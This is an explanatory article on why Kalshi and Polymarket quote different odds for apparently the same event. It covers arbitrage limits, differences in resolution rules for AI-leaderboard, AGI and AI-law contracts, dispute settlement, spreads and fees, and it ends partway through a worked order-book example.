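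After the event, the platform that sold the winning share pays the whole dollar. If one platform's YES price is usually lower, a trader who keeps repeating the trade will build up money on that platform when events happen and on the other when they don't, and has to move it before trading at full size again. Kalshi uses ordinary dollars, while Polymarket uses USDC, a digital token that stands for a dollar, and other platforms use other tokens. Moving money between them takes time and adds some risk, though much less than taking money out of Korea did in 2017.

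The law also separates the platforms' customers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises Kalshi, which mainly serves Americans. Kalshi also requires named accounts and restricts the positions traders can hold, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of forecasting accuracy on the two platforms. The commission took action against Polymarket in January 2022, and Polymarket's main site now sends Americans to a separate one. A trader who wants to buy on whichever platform is cheaper may therefore not be allowed to use one of them. Gebele and Matthes think this separation contributes to the gaps but doesn't fully explain them, because the groups of traders overlap. A few people with accounts on both platforms could in principle close any gap, but only if they had enough money between them.

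### Arbitrage inside Polymarket

Many of these obstacles disappear within Polymarket. A trader who owns one YES and one NO share in the same contract can exchange them for $1 without waiting for the event. Someone who bought the pair for 92 cents could reuse the money within seconds.

Polymarket extends this to questions with several outcomes, of which exactly one will win. Suppose YES shares in outcomes A, B and C cost 40, 35 and 28 cents, $1.03 in all. A trader buys NO on A for 60 cents and NO on B for 65. Together the two shares pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as a dollar plus a YES share in C. Polymarket's software immediately exchanges the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share. The trader sells the YES share for 28 cents and has $1.28 after spending $1.25.

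The software can't do the reverse. If the three YES shares cost only 97 cents in total, a trader has to buy all three and wait for the event to collect the dollar. In order books from spring 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of profitable mispricing in the direction that requires waiting and only 36 in the direction that doesn't. The platform, customers, currency and contract rules were the same in both cases, so the other explanations for gaps between platforms don't apply. This is the best evidence that having to wait for payment lets mispricing persist.

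Estimates of the profits from this kind of arbitrage vary widely. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) put them at about $40 million for the year to April 2025. They searched 86 million orders for cases where one account had bought or sold a combination of shares for a sure profit. About $10.6 million came from trading YES and NO in a single contract, and about $29 million from combining outcomes of the same question. The most successful account made $2 million, and the top ten made about a fifth of the total.

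Gebele and colleagues applied stricter criteria to the same twelve months and found $291,424, less than 1 percent of Saguillo and colleagues' figure. They counted a trade only if the trader had used Polymarket's swap within about ten seconds of buying the shares, or had assembled a complete set of outcomes within ten minutes. They also left out trades in a single contract, because the YES and NO order books mirror each other almost perfectly. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases made within about an hour of each other and accepted sets that lacked some unlikely outcomes.

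With a one-hour window, someone who bought YES at 40 cents and then, after the price moved, NO at 50 cents counts as an arbitrageur, even though they might have lost money had the price moved the other way. The $40 million therefore probably includes a good deal of ordinary trading that turned out well. The lower figure likely misses arbitrage that took longer to complete. The difference matters less here than it seems, since even $40 million is small next to the billions traded that year.

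Only about $95,000 of Saguillo and colleagues' total came from trades that combined separate questions with linked answers, such as who would win the election and by how much. Those trades most resemble arbitrage between platforms, because a trader has to work out that the questions are linked and Polymarket offers no swap between them. The figure comes from 13 pairs of questions about the 2024 election, so it may miss similar trades elsewhere.

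Traders are also limited by how much they can invest at the quoted prices. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), which used over 75 million order-book snapshots from 173 basketball games, found that the remaining opportunities were too thinly traded for anyone investing large sums, even though basketball is among the busiest subjects on the platform. A trader who could place $5,000 in an AI contract at a gap of 4 cents would earn about $200, but would have to read two sets of rules and wait, perhaps for a year, to be paid.

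### The largest gap that can survive

The waiting time and the risk of a mismatch can be put into a formula. Let c be what a trader pays for one YES share on the cheaper platform and one NO share on the dearer one, including fees. The pair pays $1 after T years, unless the contracts turn out to differ and both shares lose, which happens with probability m. The average payment is then 1 − m. A trader who wants a yearly return of r needs c to grow to at least c × (1 + r)^T by that time, so the pair is worth buying only if

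c < (1 − m) / (1 + r)^T.

Without fees, c is $1 minus the gap between the two YES prices. A gap survives if it is no larger than

1 − (1 − m) / (1 + r)^T,

and fees add to this cent for cent. The table gives the largest surviving gap, in cents, before fees.

| Time to payment | r = 4%, m = 0 | r = 10%, m = 0 | r = 10%, m = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 1 year | 3.8 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
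| 3 years | 11.1 | 24.9 | 26.4 |

A trader who regards the pair as almost as safe as a government bond might accept a return of 4 percent. One who worries about differences in the rules, or about a platform failing to pay, would want more. Kalshi's published fee for each share is 7 cents times p × (1 − p), where p is the price in dollars. The fee is highest, at 1.75 cents, when the price is 50 cents. With that fee, a trader who wants 10 percent would not trade on a gap of almost 11 cents a year before settlement, even if the contracts were identical.

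For contracts with distant deadlines and low prices, the limit set by arbitrage barely restricts how far apart prices can be. Suppose one platform prices an event at 20 cents, the contract pays in three years, and traders want a return of 10 percent a year. The price on the other platform could be anywhere from zero to about 45 cents without giving traders an arbitrage that earns that return.

T can also be shorter than the time to the deadline. A contract on whether a company will announce something before 2028 can pay YES holders as soon as the announcement comes, while NO holders have to wait until the deadline. If the event is likely to happen early, traders will leave a smaller gap than they would if T ran to the deadline. The gap is also smaller if traders expect the prices to meet before payment, although Shleifer and Vishny's example shows why they may not want to rely on this.

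Gebele and Matthes found typical gaps of 2 to 4 cents after costs, in contracts that mostly stayed open for several weeks. Under the formula, a required return of 10 percent a year allows a gap of only about 1 cent over six weeks. For a 3-cent gap to last, traders would have to want about 30 percent a year, or see a 2 percent chance that both shares lose, or some mixture of the two.

A 2 percent chance of a mismatch is plausible, even modest, for contracts with separately written rules. A required return of 68 percent a year is also plausible, because the few people able to trade on both platforms may have better uses for their money. Anyone who could earn 1 percent a week elsewhere, which compounds to 68 percent a year, would ignore a gap of nearly 6 cents on a six-week contract.

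The formula does worse near the deadline. Two weeks before payment, a required return of 10 percent allows a gap of less than half a cent, and the gap should shrink steadily as the date approaches. Yet Clinton and Huang found that arbitrage opportunities in the 2024 campaign peaked in the final two weeks, and the gap between Intrade and Betfair in 2012 was widest on election night. The wait for payment can't explain those cases. More likely, a rush of new customers moved prices on one platform, and the people able to trade on both had already committed their money or couldn't move it fast enough. The formula applies to a market with enough patient arbitrageurs, which a platform may not have during an exciting event.

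### Whether the traders simply disagree

A simpler explanation for the gaps is that traders on different platforms believe different things. Kalshi's customers are mostly Americans trading under their own names, while many of Polymarket's live elsewhere and are used to cryptocurrency. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, a difference in beliefs is enough to produce different prices.

Gebele and Matthes argue that disagreement between traders does not explain the gap between Kalshi and Polymarket in the 2024 election. Everybody had the same information, they say, so the gap must have come from obstacles to arbitrage. This argument is weak because people who read the same polls can still disagree about who will win, and many of them trade because they do. Gebele and Matthes also write that prices reflect the beliefs local to each platform, which is hard to reconcile with ruling out disagreement.

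Disagreement between traders can't keep a gap open on its own, because an arbitrageur can profit from the gap without knowing who is right. The gap lasts only if there are also obstacles to arbitrage.

Waiting for payment, paying in full and moving money between platforms could allow a gap in either direction, so these obstacles do not on their own explain why one platform's price would stay higher for months. The most likely cause is different demand on each platform, which could come from different beliefs or from customers who like betting on a particular side.

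Research on twin shares supports this. Froot and Dabora found in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* that when the stock market on which one twin mostly traded went up, that twin's price tended to rise relative to the other's. They tested differences in dividends, spending, voting rights, currencies and taxes, and only taxes explained any of the pattern. The two main remaining possibilities were local changes in investor mood and barriers between the markets. *Limited Arbitrage, Segmentation, and Investor Heterogeneity* (2021) combines the two, attributing the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell to investors who disagree and arbitrageurs who can't fully respond.

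In the bitcoin data, too, prices outside America and Europe were almost always above the American price, and the gaps opened when bitcoin was rising fast. Makarov and Schoar suggest that buyers in countries with strict capital controls or weak banks valued bitcoin more. Capital controls let that preference raise the local price.

Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Anomalies*, concluded that limits on what arbitrageurs can do explain all the cases they examined of identical assets at different prices, including twin shares. Those limits do explain why the gaps last. When a pair of companies announced a merger, their share prices converged at once, though Dutch and British investors presumably didn't change their opinions that day. Before the announcement, differences in local demand could determine which share was more expensive.

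For event contracts too, the obstacles probably limit how far apart two prices can be, and traders' beliefs and tastes probably determine where in that range the prices fall. A gap within the range may therefore reflect a real difference of opinion between two groups of traders, but it doesn't show which group is better informed.

If two platforms show nearly the same price for an event three years away, arbitrage is unlikely to be the reason, so two separate groups of traders may have reached a similar view. The agreement would be less informative if one group had copied the other. There is some evidence of copying, since Kalshi's price tended to follow Polymarket's in the 2024 election.

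## Checking whether two contracts pay on the same event

Even a 2 percent chance that two contracts pay on different events can keep their prices a few cents apart. You can judge that chance only by reading both sets of resolution rules, which specify the source, deadline and exceptions that determine whether a contract pays. Anyone using the prices as odds needs to make the same check, because prices for different events can differ and both be right.

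### Comparing the rules

Gebele and Matthes sort the differences between platforms' rules into three groups: the source that decides the outcome, the exact time that counts, and the exceptions. The list should also include who settles disputes and the event itself, which often differs between contracts with similar titles.

| Compare | Question to answer | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen, and to whom? | One named AI model leads a ranking, or any model from a company does |
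| Source | Whose record counts? | The weather station in Central Park, or the one at LaGuardia Airport |
| Deadline | At what time, and in which time zone? | 10 a.m. or noon Eastern time |
| Exceptions | What follows a tie, a death or a missing source? | Tied companies share the dollar, or the first in the alphabet takes it |
| Disputes | Who decides when people disagree? | The platform's staff, or a vote |

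The one-sentence summaries that many sites display are too short to show whether two contracts pay on the same event. In the summary of Kalshi's contract on the best coding model of 2026, a company wins if it has the top-ranked model on LiveBench on 31 December. The full terms, Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, add that the ranking counts as of 10 a.m. Eastern time, later corrections to it do not count, and companies tied for first place share the $1 payout.

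Rules can also change after people have read them. Polymarket can publish "additional context" for a contract that is already trading, but it is not allowed to change the question's basic intent. In October 2025 Kalshi went further with its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025), which amended contracts it had already certified to its regulator. The comparison is therefore worth repeating shortly before a deadline.

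Kalshi and Polymarket settle their New York temperature contracts using different weather stations, which often record different temperatures. Suppose Central Park, which Kalshi uses, reaches 41 degrees and LaGuardia, which Polymarket uses, reaches 42. Someone who bought YES on 42 at Kalshi and NO on 42 at Polymarket loses both bets. Gebele and Matthes rechecked the pairs they had matched as equivalent, using the stated rules and, where they could, the actual outcomes. The different weather stations were the only mismatch they found. That is encouraging, but checking outcomes can't detect a difference between two contracts' exceptions if nothing has triggered them yet.

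### Identical, subset, overlapping, unrelated

Two contracts are identical if, in every possible outcome, either both pay or neither does. Their prices should then match, except for differences caused by trading costs, the wait for payment and other obstacles to arbitrage.

A subset contract pays only when another contract also pays. Gebele and Matthes use the 2028 presidential election as an example. If J.D. Vance wins, a Republican has won, so a contract on Vance should never cost more than a contract on any Republican. If Vance costs 48 cents on one platform and the Republican contract costs 45 on another, a trader can buy YES on the Republican for 45 cents and NO on Vance for 52, or 97 cents in all. The pair pays $1 if Vance wins or the Republicans lose, and $2 if a different Republican wins, although Gebele and Matthes describe the payment as a fixed $1.

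A contract on a narrower event usually costs less than one on the broader event that includes it, and the difference estimates the chance that the broader event happens without the narrower one. If a contract on a Republican win costs 45 cents and one on a Vance win costs 25, the prices imply about a 20 percent chance that another Republican wins. The average of the two prices, 35 cents, doesn't correspond to the probability of any particular event.

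In the 2024 election, Kalshi's contract was the narrower one because it paid on the inauguration rather than on the networks' calls. Mortality rates give a rough estimate of the risk that the declared winner would not take office. An American man of 78, Donald Trump's age at the time, has a roughly 1 percent chance of dying in any eleven weeks, about the time between the election and the inauguration. That risk would explain about a third of the average 3-cent gap, and none of it when Kalshi's price was higher.

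Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts on OpenAI's stock-market debut probably also pay on different events, one a subset of the other. According to Dune's *Prediction Market 2026 Mega IPOs*, the price for a debut by the end of 2026 fell over the summer from 86 to 64 cents on Kalshi and from 71 to 53 on Polymarket. Dune concludes that the platforms broadly agree on the timing, but notes that Polymarket counts the first day of trading. If Kalshi's contract pays on an earlier step, such as a formal announcement, any debut that pays on Polymarket would also pay on Kalshi, so Polymarket's contract should be cheaper. It was cheaper at every date Dune gives. The final 11-cent gap would then be the chance that OpenAI takes the earlier step in time but its shares start trading only in 2027.

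Overlapping contracts concern much the same event and usually pay together, but either can pay without the other. The temperature contracts overlap in this sense. If a and b are the chances that contracts A and B pay, then

a − b = (chance that only A pays) − (chance that only B pays).

The gap between two accurate prices can't be larger than the chance that exactly one of the contracts pays. To check how much of a gap the rules explain, a reader can list the situations in which only one contract would pay and put a rough probability on each. If the probabilities add up to 2 percent and the prices are 10 points apart, differences in the rules explain at most 2 of those points, and the other 8 need another explanation.

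Unrelated contracts concern different events, and the price of one puts no useful limit on the price of the other. Gebele and Matthes call such contracts "independent" and give the example of Trump's victory in 2024 and a Democratic majority in the Senate. These events are not statistically independent, since the same swing of voters would affect both. Gebele and Matthes also put overlapping contracts in this class, which is reasonable for a study of arbitrage because neither kind offers a sure profit. The distinction matters when reading prices, because an overlapping contract is still evidence about the event and an unrelated one may not be.

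Comparison sites can mistakenly pair contracts that pay on different events. In March 2026, Prediction Hunt's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* paired Kalshi's LiveBench contract with a Polymarket contract on which company would first reach a score of 1,550 on Arena's general text ranking. The page reported an "active arbitrage window" and averaged OpenAI's prices, 33 percent on Kalshi and 8.5 percent on Polymarket, to get 21 percent.

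A trader who believed the page could have bought YES on OpenAI at Polymarket for 12 cents and NO at Kalshi for 69 cents, expecting a guaranteed $1 for 81 cents. The table shows what the two contracts together would actually pay.

| Outcome for OpenAI | YES on Polymarket | NO on Kalshi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to 1,550 and leads LiveBench | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| First to 1,550 only | $1 | $1 | $2 |
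| Leads LiveBench only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Neither | $0 | $1 | $1 |

If both midpoints were accurate, the chance of losing everything was at least 33 − 8.5 = 24.5 percent. The average payment was 8.5 + 67 = 75.5 cents, less than the 81 cents the pair cost. Both rule texts were on the same web page as the supposed arbitrage, so a trader could have avoided the trade by spending a minute reading them.

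### Who decides the outcome

Polymarket leaves most decisions about outcomes to its users. According to Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750, through UMA, a separate blockchain system for settling questions of fact. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. An objector must put up an equal bond, which leads to a new proposal. If somebody disputes that one too, holders of UMA's digital token vote after one or two days of debate. A disputed contract takes four to six days to pay.

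UMA's voters may have money in the contracts they judge. Miller (2026) reports in *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* that almost 20 percent of the judges had financial ties to the outcomes. When a rule is vague, the result may therefore depend partly on who holds the tokens, though this finding doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly.

Kalshi's employees decide how its contracts settle. Traders can request settlement, but according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, the request is only a suggestion to Kalshi's markets team. In a dispute, a committee of the board can make a binding ruling. Kalshi can also pay everyone the last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to determine.

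These procedures produced different results after the Super Bowl in February 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, trading on who would perform at the game exceeded $47.3 million on Kalshi and $10 million on Polymarket. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in Bad Bunny's halftime show, dancing and mouthing the words without a microphone. Polymarket counted this as performing and paid YES holders. Kalshi's rules excluded people who only danced or appeared on stage, but it was unclear whether Cardi B had sung. Kalshi froze trading and settled at the last price, 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO.

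Someone who had bought YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket received 26 cents for a pair that should have paid a dollar, while someone with the opposite pair received $1.74. Kalshi's rules defined the event narrowly, so its contract was more likely to be the one that paid in only some of the cases covered by the other. The safer trade in that situation is to buy NO on the narrower contract and YES on the broader one.

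One Kalshi customer complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and asked for about $3,700. The regulator stayed out of the dispute, stressing that platforms operate under rulebooks they write themselves. Traders therefore can't count on the regulator to reconcile two platforms' decisions.

Platforms may also treat deaths differently. On 28 February 2026, Kalshi stopped trading in a contract on Iran, after people had traded about $21.7 million, and paid the last price before the death of the person concerned. Days later it proposed adding this treatment to its general rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. The rule would apply to any contract whose main subject is a person, which could include one on whether the head of an AI company will leave by a certain date. On another platform, that person's death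 might count as leaving.

### AI leaderboards

Leaderboard contracts look easy to compare because they are settled using a public website. Both platforms' monthly contracts use Arena's text ranking without style control. Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, and it can change the order of the models. The table compares the contracts for December 2026, using Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* and DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026).

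| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | One named model | The company whose model leads |
| Time on 31 December | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| Tie in rank | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order of companies |
| Arena unavailable | Kalshi determines the payout | Wait for its return, or pay "Other" if it never returns |

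Several models can realistically share first place, because Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate statistically. The higher score then breaks the tie. On 24 November the three leading models were all Google's, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523.

Kalshi's contracts name a model and Polymarket's name a company, and this difference has mattered much more than the two hours between their checks. DeFi Rate lists the results for the fifteen months from August 2025 to October 2026. In twelve of them, the model that won on Kalshi belonged to the company that won on Polymarket. In July, September and October 2026, every model listed on Kalshi lost, while Polymarket paid on Anthropic twice and Google once. Anyone who held YES on one of Kalshi's three October models and NO on Google at Polymarket lost both bets. The results differed in 20 percent of the months,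 ten times the 2 percent chance of a mismatch that would explain an ordinary price gap.

DeFi Rate warns against estimating Anthropic's odds by adding up the prices of Kalshi's Claude models, since an unlisted Claude model might win. The sum is still useful as a minimum. If two Claude models cost 30 and 15 cents on Kalshi, Anthropic should cost at least about 45 cents on Polymarket, because Anthropic wins in nearly every case where a listed Claude model does. The exceptions are a change of leader between 10 a.m. and noon and a tie that the two platforms break differently.

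Polymarket's own contracts also differ from one another. Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24?* reproduces the rules of a Polymarket contract on individual models, which used Arena's scores with style control on. The contract in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8* used ranks with style control off and put models missing from the list under "Other". A holder of "Other" in the second contract could therefore win in the same situation where every YES share on Kalshi pays nothing.

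Another Polymarket contract, described in Orrery's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?*, pays if a company reaches first place by the end of the year. Any company that leads on 31 December has reached first place by then, so the contract on leading at the end of December should be cheaper. The price difference can be large for a company that often takes the lead and loses it again.

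Polymarket has changed the source it uses to settle contracts on the best AI model for coding. Its March 2026 contract used LiveBench, according to Struct's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model for coding on March 31*. By July it used Arena under almost the same title, as Struct's *Will Amazon have the best coding AI model* shows. Kalshi's year-end contract uses LiveBench, so its source matched Polymarket's in March but not in July.

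Even contracts on the same platform can treat ties differently. Kalshi's contract on the top language model of 2024 paid NO on a tie, according to the rules a Manifold user quotes in *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*. Kalshi's coding contract splits the dollar, so in a three-way tie each YES share pays 33 cents and each NO share pays 67. Under Polymarket's rules for March 2026, a tie between Anthropic and OpenAI would have paid Anthropic in full because its name comes first alphabetically. The Manifold question used the result of Kalshi's 2025 contract, except that a tie would count as 50 percent for each model, so its forecast and Kalshi's price are for practically the same event.

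### The LiveBench contract and the panel

In August 2026, a panel put Anthropic's chance of winning Kalshi's LiveBench contract about 25 percentage points below the market price. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was then in first place with 85.99 points, about two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had four of the top six models and had not yet released a version of GPT-5.6 under Codex, its name for coding models. According to 商傳媒, seven of the eight panel members thought such a release was the event most likely to change the race.

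The rules explain little of this 25-point difference. The panel was forecasting Kalshi's contract, including the possibility that a company without a listing would win, so the price and the forecast concern the same event. The rest is a difference of opinion, which arbitrage can't remove because nobody can trade with the panel.

商傳媒 describes the forecasters as an "AI panel" of experts from different fields but names none of the eight. The phrase could mean eight language models asked for forecasts or eight people who study AI. Without names or a track record, the panel's forecast is weak evidence against the price and more useful as a list of things that could go wrong for Anthropic.

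One of those, a win by a company without a Kalshi contract, was plausible. Abacus.AI had no contract and held fifth place with 82.47 points, about 3.5 behind the leader. It had made its model by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Abacus.AI led on 31 December, the NO shares of all nine listed companies would each pay $1.

The nine YES prices should therefore add up to less than a dollar. Someone who bought one NO share in each of the nine contracts would collect $8 if a listed company won alone and $9 if an unlisted one did. If the YES prices added up to a full dollar, the nine NO shares would cost about $8 before fees and spreads, so the buyer would have a chance at an extra dollar with almost no risk of loss. Scaling the nine prices up until they total 100 percent, as people often do with a list of outcomes, would also be a mistake, because it treats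 a win by an unlisted company as impossible and raises the listed companies' odds.

*CODINGMODEL* doesn't require that people be able to use the leading model. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 for several weeks in June because of American export controls. Under the terms, a suspended model would still win if LiveBench kept it in first place at 10 a.m. on the day. The price therefore doesn't measure the chance that Anthropic will offer the best coding tool at the end of 2026.

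### Different definitions of AGI

No public ranking determines whether a company has built AGI, so platforms have had to write their own tests. These tests differed widely among the questions open in 2025.

Metaculus asked when a single system would meet a set of measurable conditions. Among other things, the system had to average at least 90 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with at least 75 percent in every subject. It also had to solve at least 90 percent of the programming problems in the APPS test on the first attempt and have general robotic skills. A Manifold user asked whether AI would be able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. Polymarket and Kalshi offered contracts on whether OpenAI would announce that it had built AGI.

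The Metaculus and Manifold questions overlap, but a system could satisfy one and not the other. One that could do all intellectual work but couldn't control a robot would meet Manifold's definition but not Metaculus's. One that did well on Metaculus's tests and could control a robot might still be unable to run a company or do original research, so it would meet only Metaculus's definition. In 2025 Manifold put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 47 percent, while Metaculus forecast it for about the middle of 2030. Part of that difference may come from Metaculus's robot requirement, which many people expected to take longer to meet than the intellectual ones.

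Announcing AGI and building it are different events. A company could announce AGI to attract customers or investors without having built it, or could build it and avoid the word. In 2025, contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI that year traded at around 25 percent, while Manifold's question on AGI itself stood at 14 percent. If a company could announce AGI only after building it, an announcement could not be more likely than AGI itself. Traders evidently thought OpenAI might announce AGI before building it, although the two markets had different traders, who may also have simply disagreed.

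Manifold's questions on successive years are nested, since AGI before 2026 would also be AGI before 2029. The probability was 14 percent for the earlier deadline and 57 percent for the later one, which leaves 43 percent for 2026 through 2028. This subtraction is valid because both questions used the same definition on the same platform. Subtracting Manifold's 14 percent from a Metaculus figure for a later year would combine the effect of the extra time with the effect of the different definition.

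These questions also settle differently. Traders can check an announcement in a day, but reasonable people could disagree for years about whether a definition as broad as "any intellectual task" has been met. On Manifold, the person who opened the question normally decides the result, so a forecaster has to predict that person's judgement as well as the technology.

### "Passed", "signed" and "in force"

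In contracts about laws, the most important word is often the verb. The contract on a data-centre moratorium, which Struct later showed at 100 percent, is titled "AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?". The title doesn't specify which legislature counts or whether a governor or president must sign the moratorium. A company planning where to build data centres would need to know both before relying on the price.

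In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, and the governor vetoed it a month later. A contract on whether the bill would pass the legislature that year should have resolved YES, and a contract on whether it would become law should have resolved NO. The two prices could have differed widely all summer and both been accurate.

The EU AI Act shows how a deadline can make similar contracts pay differently. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024, and the member states' governments approved it in May. It entered into force on 1 August, and its first prohibitions applied from February 2025. With a deadline of 30 June 2024, a contract on Parliament approving the act would have paid, but one on the act being in force would not. Contracts on amendments to the act would have the same problem, and traders would also need to check whether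 delaying one of the act's deadlines counts as a change.

If contracts on the same American federal bill have the same deadline, their prices should follow a partial order. "Passes the House" should cost at least as much as "passes both houses", which should cost at least as much as "becomes law". "Signed by the president" should cost no more than "becomes law", because a bill can also become law if Congress overrides a veto, or if the president leaves it unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session. "In force" should also cost no more than "becomes law", since some laws take effect later. "Signed" and "in force" have no set order, because the president may sign a law that starts in a year, and a law passed over a veto may start at once.

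The definition of the event also needs checking, because Congress often puts AI provisions into larger bills, such as the annual defence bill. A paragraph in that bill might count as a federal AI law under one contract's rules, while another contract might require a separate act.

Once the wordings are clear, a reader can learn more from two different contracts than from two identical ones. Suppose one platform prices "passes both houses before 2028" at 30 percent and another prices "becomes law before 2028" at 18 percent. If both prices are roughly right, the bill has an 18 in 30, or 60 percent, chance of becoming law in time once it passes. An official who thinks a veto very unlikely has reason to suspect that one of the prices is wrong, or that traders expect the bill to pass too close to the deadline to become law in time.

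## Checking whether anyone could trade at the quoted price

Two contracts that pay on exactly the same event can show different percentages because one of those percentages isn't a price at which anyone could trade. Checking this requires each platform's order book and some arithmetic, and it often removes much of the gap.

### What the displayed percentage stands for

The displayed price may be the midpoint between the bid and the ask, the price of the last trade, or the ask. These are nearly the same in a busy contract with a one-cent spread, but they can be many points apart in a thinly traded one.

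The midpoint of a wide spread is weak evidence of what traders believe. If the bid is 15 cents and the ask is 25, the screen shows 20 percent. A trader who puts the chance at 16 percent or 24 percent has no reason to trade at either price. Unless someone posts a better bid or ask, the screen shows 20 percent whether the typical estimate is 16 or 24.

Polymarket's switch to the last trade when the spread exceeds 10 cents can make the displayed price jump without a new trade. For example, with a best bid of 15 cents and a best ask of 25, the display shows the midpoint, 20 percent. If the buyer at 15 cents withdraws and the next bid is 14, the spread becomes 11 cents and the display switches to the last trade. If that trade was at 25 cents three weeks ago, the display rises to 25 percent even though the best bid has fallen. The last trade may also have been tiny. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found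 that the median trade in political contracts was about 45 shares on both Kalshi and Polymarket, or about $11 at 25 cents a share.

A quote can also apply to only a few dollars' worth of shares. If the bid is 15 cents and the ask is 25 cents, someone who offers to buy ten shares at 20 cents raises the midpoint from 20 to 22.5 percent and risks $2.

### The Anthropic valuation contract

On 4 November 2026, Polymarket showed an 18 percent chance that Anthropic's stock-market debut would value the company at between $1.75 and $2.00 trillion. A YES share cost 21 cents and a NO share cost 85, so buying both, which guaranteed a $1 payout, cost $1.06. The extra 6 cents is the spread. The NO price of 85 cents implied a bid of 15 for YES, and the 18 percent was the midpoint between that bid and the 21-cent ask. When only the two purchase prices are visible, adding them and subtracting 100 cents gives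 the spread.

Nobody could buy or sell at 18 cents by accepting an existing offer. The FAQ on the same page listed the chance as 21 percent, which was the ask. The table shows the four highest-priced outcomes, in cents.

| Valuation | Displayed | Bid | Ask | Spread | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6% | 5.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 66% | 62.7 | 68.3 | 5.6 | $67,976 |
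| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 15.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 3.2 | 11.1 | 7.9 | $52,326 |

The quote for $2.00–2.25 trillion was the worst of the four. The display showed 7 percent, but a buyer paid 11.1 cents and a seller received 3.2. The bids across all eight outcomes add up to 88 cents, 26 cents less than the asks. That gap leaves a lot of room for error in each midpoint.

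These spreads are wide even for Polymarket. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured spreads on 600 Polymarket contracts, using order-book data from 21 February to 15 April 2026. The sample included the 100 most heavily traded contracts and 500 drawn at random from those with at least 100 trades. The median spread was 13 percent of the midpoint for contracts priced between 10 and 20 cents, and 4 percent for those between 60 and 70 cents. The Anthropic outcomes in those ranges had spreads of 33 and 9 percent, wider than at least three quarters of the contracts with similar prices. The comparison is rough, because each range contained fewer than thirty contracts and most of the sample concerned cryptocurrency or sport.

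### Comparing two platforms after fees

Comparing prices across platforms requires the bid and the ask from both, recorded in the same minute. Prices move with news, and at different speeds on different platforms, so a noon price from one site and a three o'clock price from another can show a gap that never existed.

The next step is to subtract fees. Polymarket and Kalshi use the same formula to charge a taker, a trader who accepts an offer already in the order book: a rate times p × (1 − p), where p is the price in dollars. Kalshi's rate is 7 cents in every category, according to a guide by River Markets. Polymarket's rate varies by category and changes from time to time. On 20 November 2026 it rose from 4 cents to 5 for technology and finance contracts and fell from 4 cents to 1 for politics other than elections. Contracts on geopolitics have no fee. A contract on an AI law would presumably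 count as politics, but Polymarket publishes the rate for each contract. The table gives the fees in cents per share.

| Price | Kalshi | Polymarket, technology | Polymarket, politics except elections | Kalshi plus Polymarket technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 95 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 15 or 85 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 1.53 |
| 30 or 70 | 1.47 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 2.52 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 3.00 |

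A maker, who posts an offer and waits for somebody to accept it, pays no fee on Polymarket and about a quarter of the taker's rate on Kalshi. An arbitrageur who posts offers on both platforms could therefore pay less than the table shows. But if somebody accepts only one of the offers, the arbitrageur is left with an ordinary bet, so taker fees are the safer assumption.

Gebele and Matthes assumed no fee on Polymarket when they measured the typical gap. Polymarket now charges one on AI contracts in its technology category, so prices can differ by up to 1.25 cents more before traders have a reason to close the gap.

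The gap that a trader could actually profit from is

bid on the dearer platform − ask on the cheaper platform − both fees.

For example, if Kalshi listed the same $1.75–2.00 trillion outcome with a bid of 24 cents and an ask of 27, its midpoint would be 25.5 percent against Polymarket's 18, an apparent gap of 7.5 points. A trader would buy YES on Polymarket at 21 cents and NO on Kalshi at 76, for a total of 97 cents. Current fees would add 0.83 cents on Polymarket and 1.28 on Kalshi, bringing the total to 99.1 cents. That leaves less than 1 cent of the 7.5-point gap, before allowing for the wait until payment.

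A negative result would mean that no trader could profit from the difference. The two groups of traders might still disagree, but the prices would not be evidence of it.

### The price of a larger order

The best bid and ask may apply to only a handful of shares, so the next step is to calculate the average price per share of a $1,000 order and a $10,000 order. Each order fills from the cheapest offer upwards until the money is spent. The table shows a made-up order book for a contract with a bid of 15 cents and an ask of 21 cents.

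| Ask | Shares on offer | Cost of all of them | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 cents | 2,000 | $420 | $420 |
| 23 cents | 2,000 | $460 | $880 |
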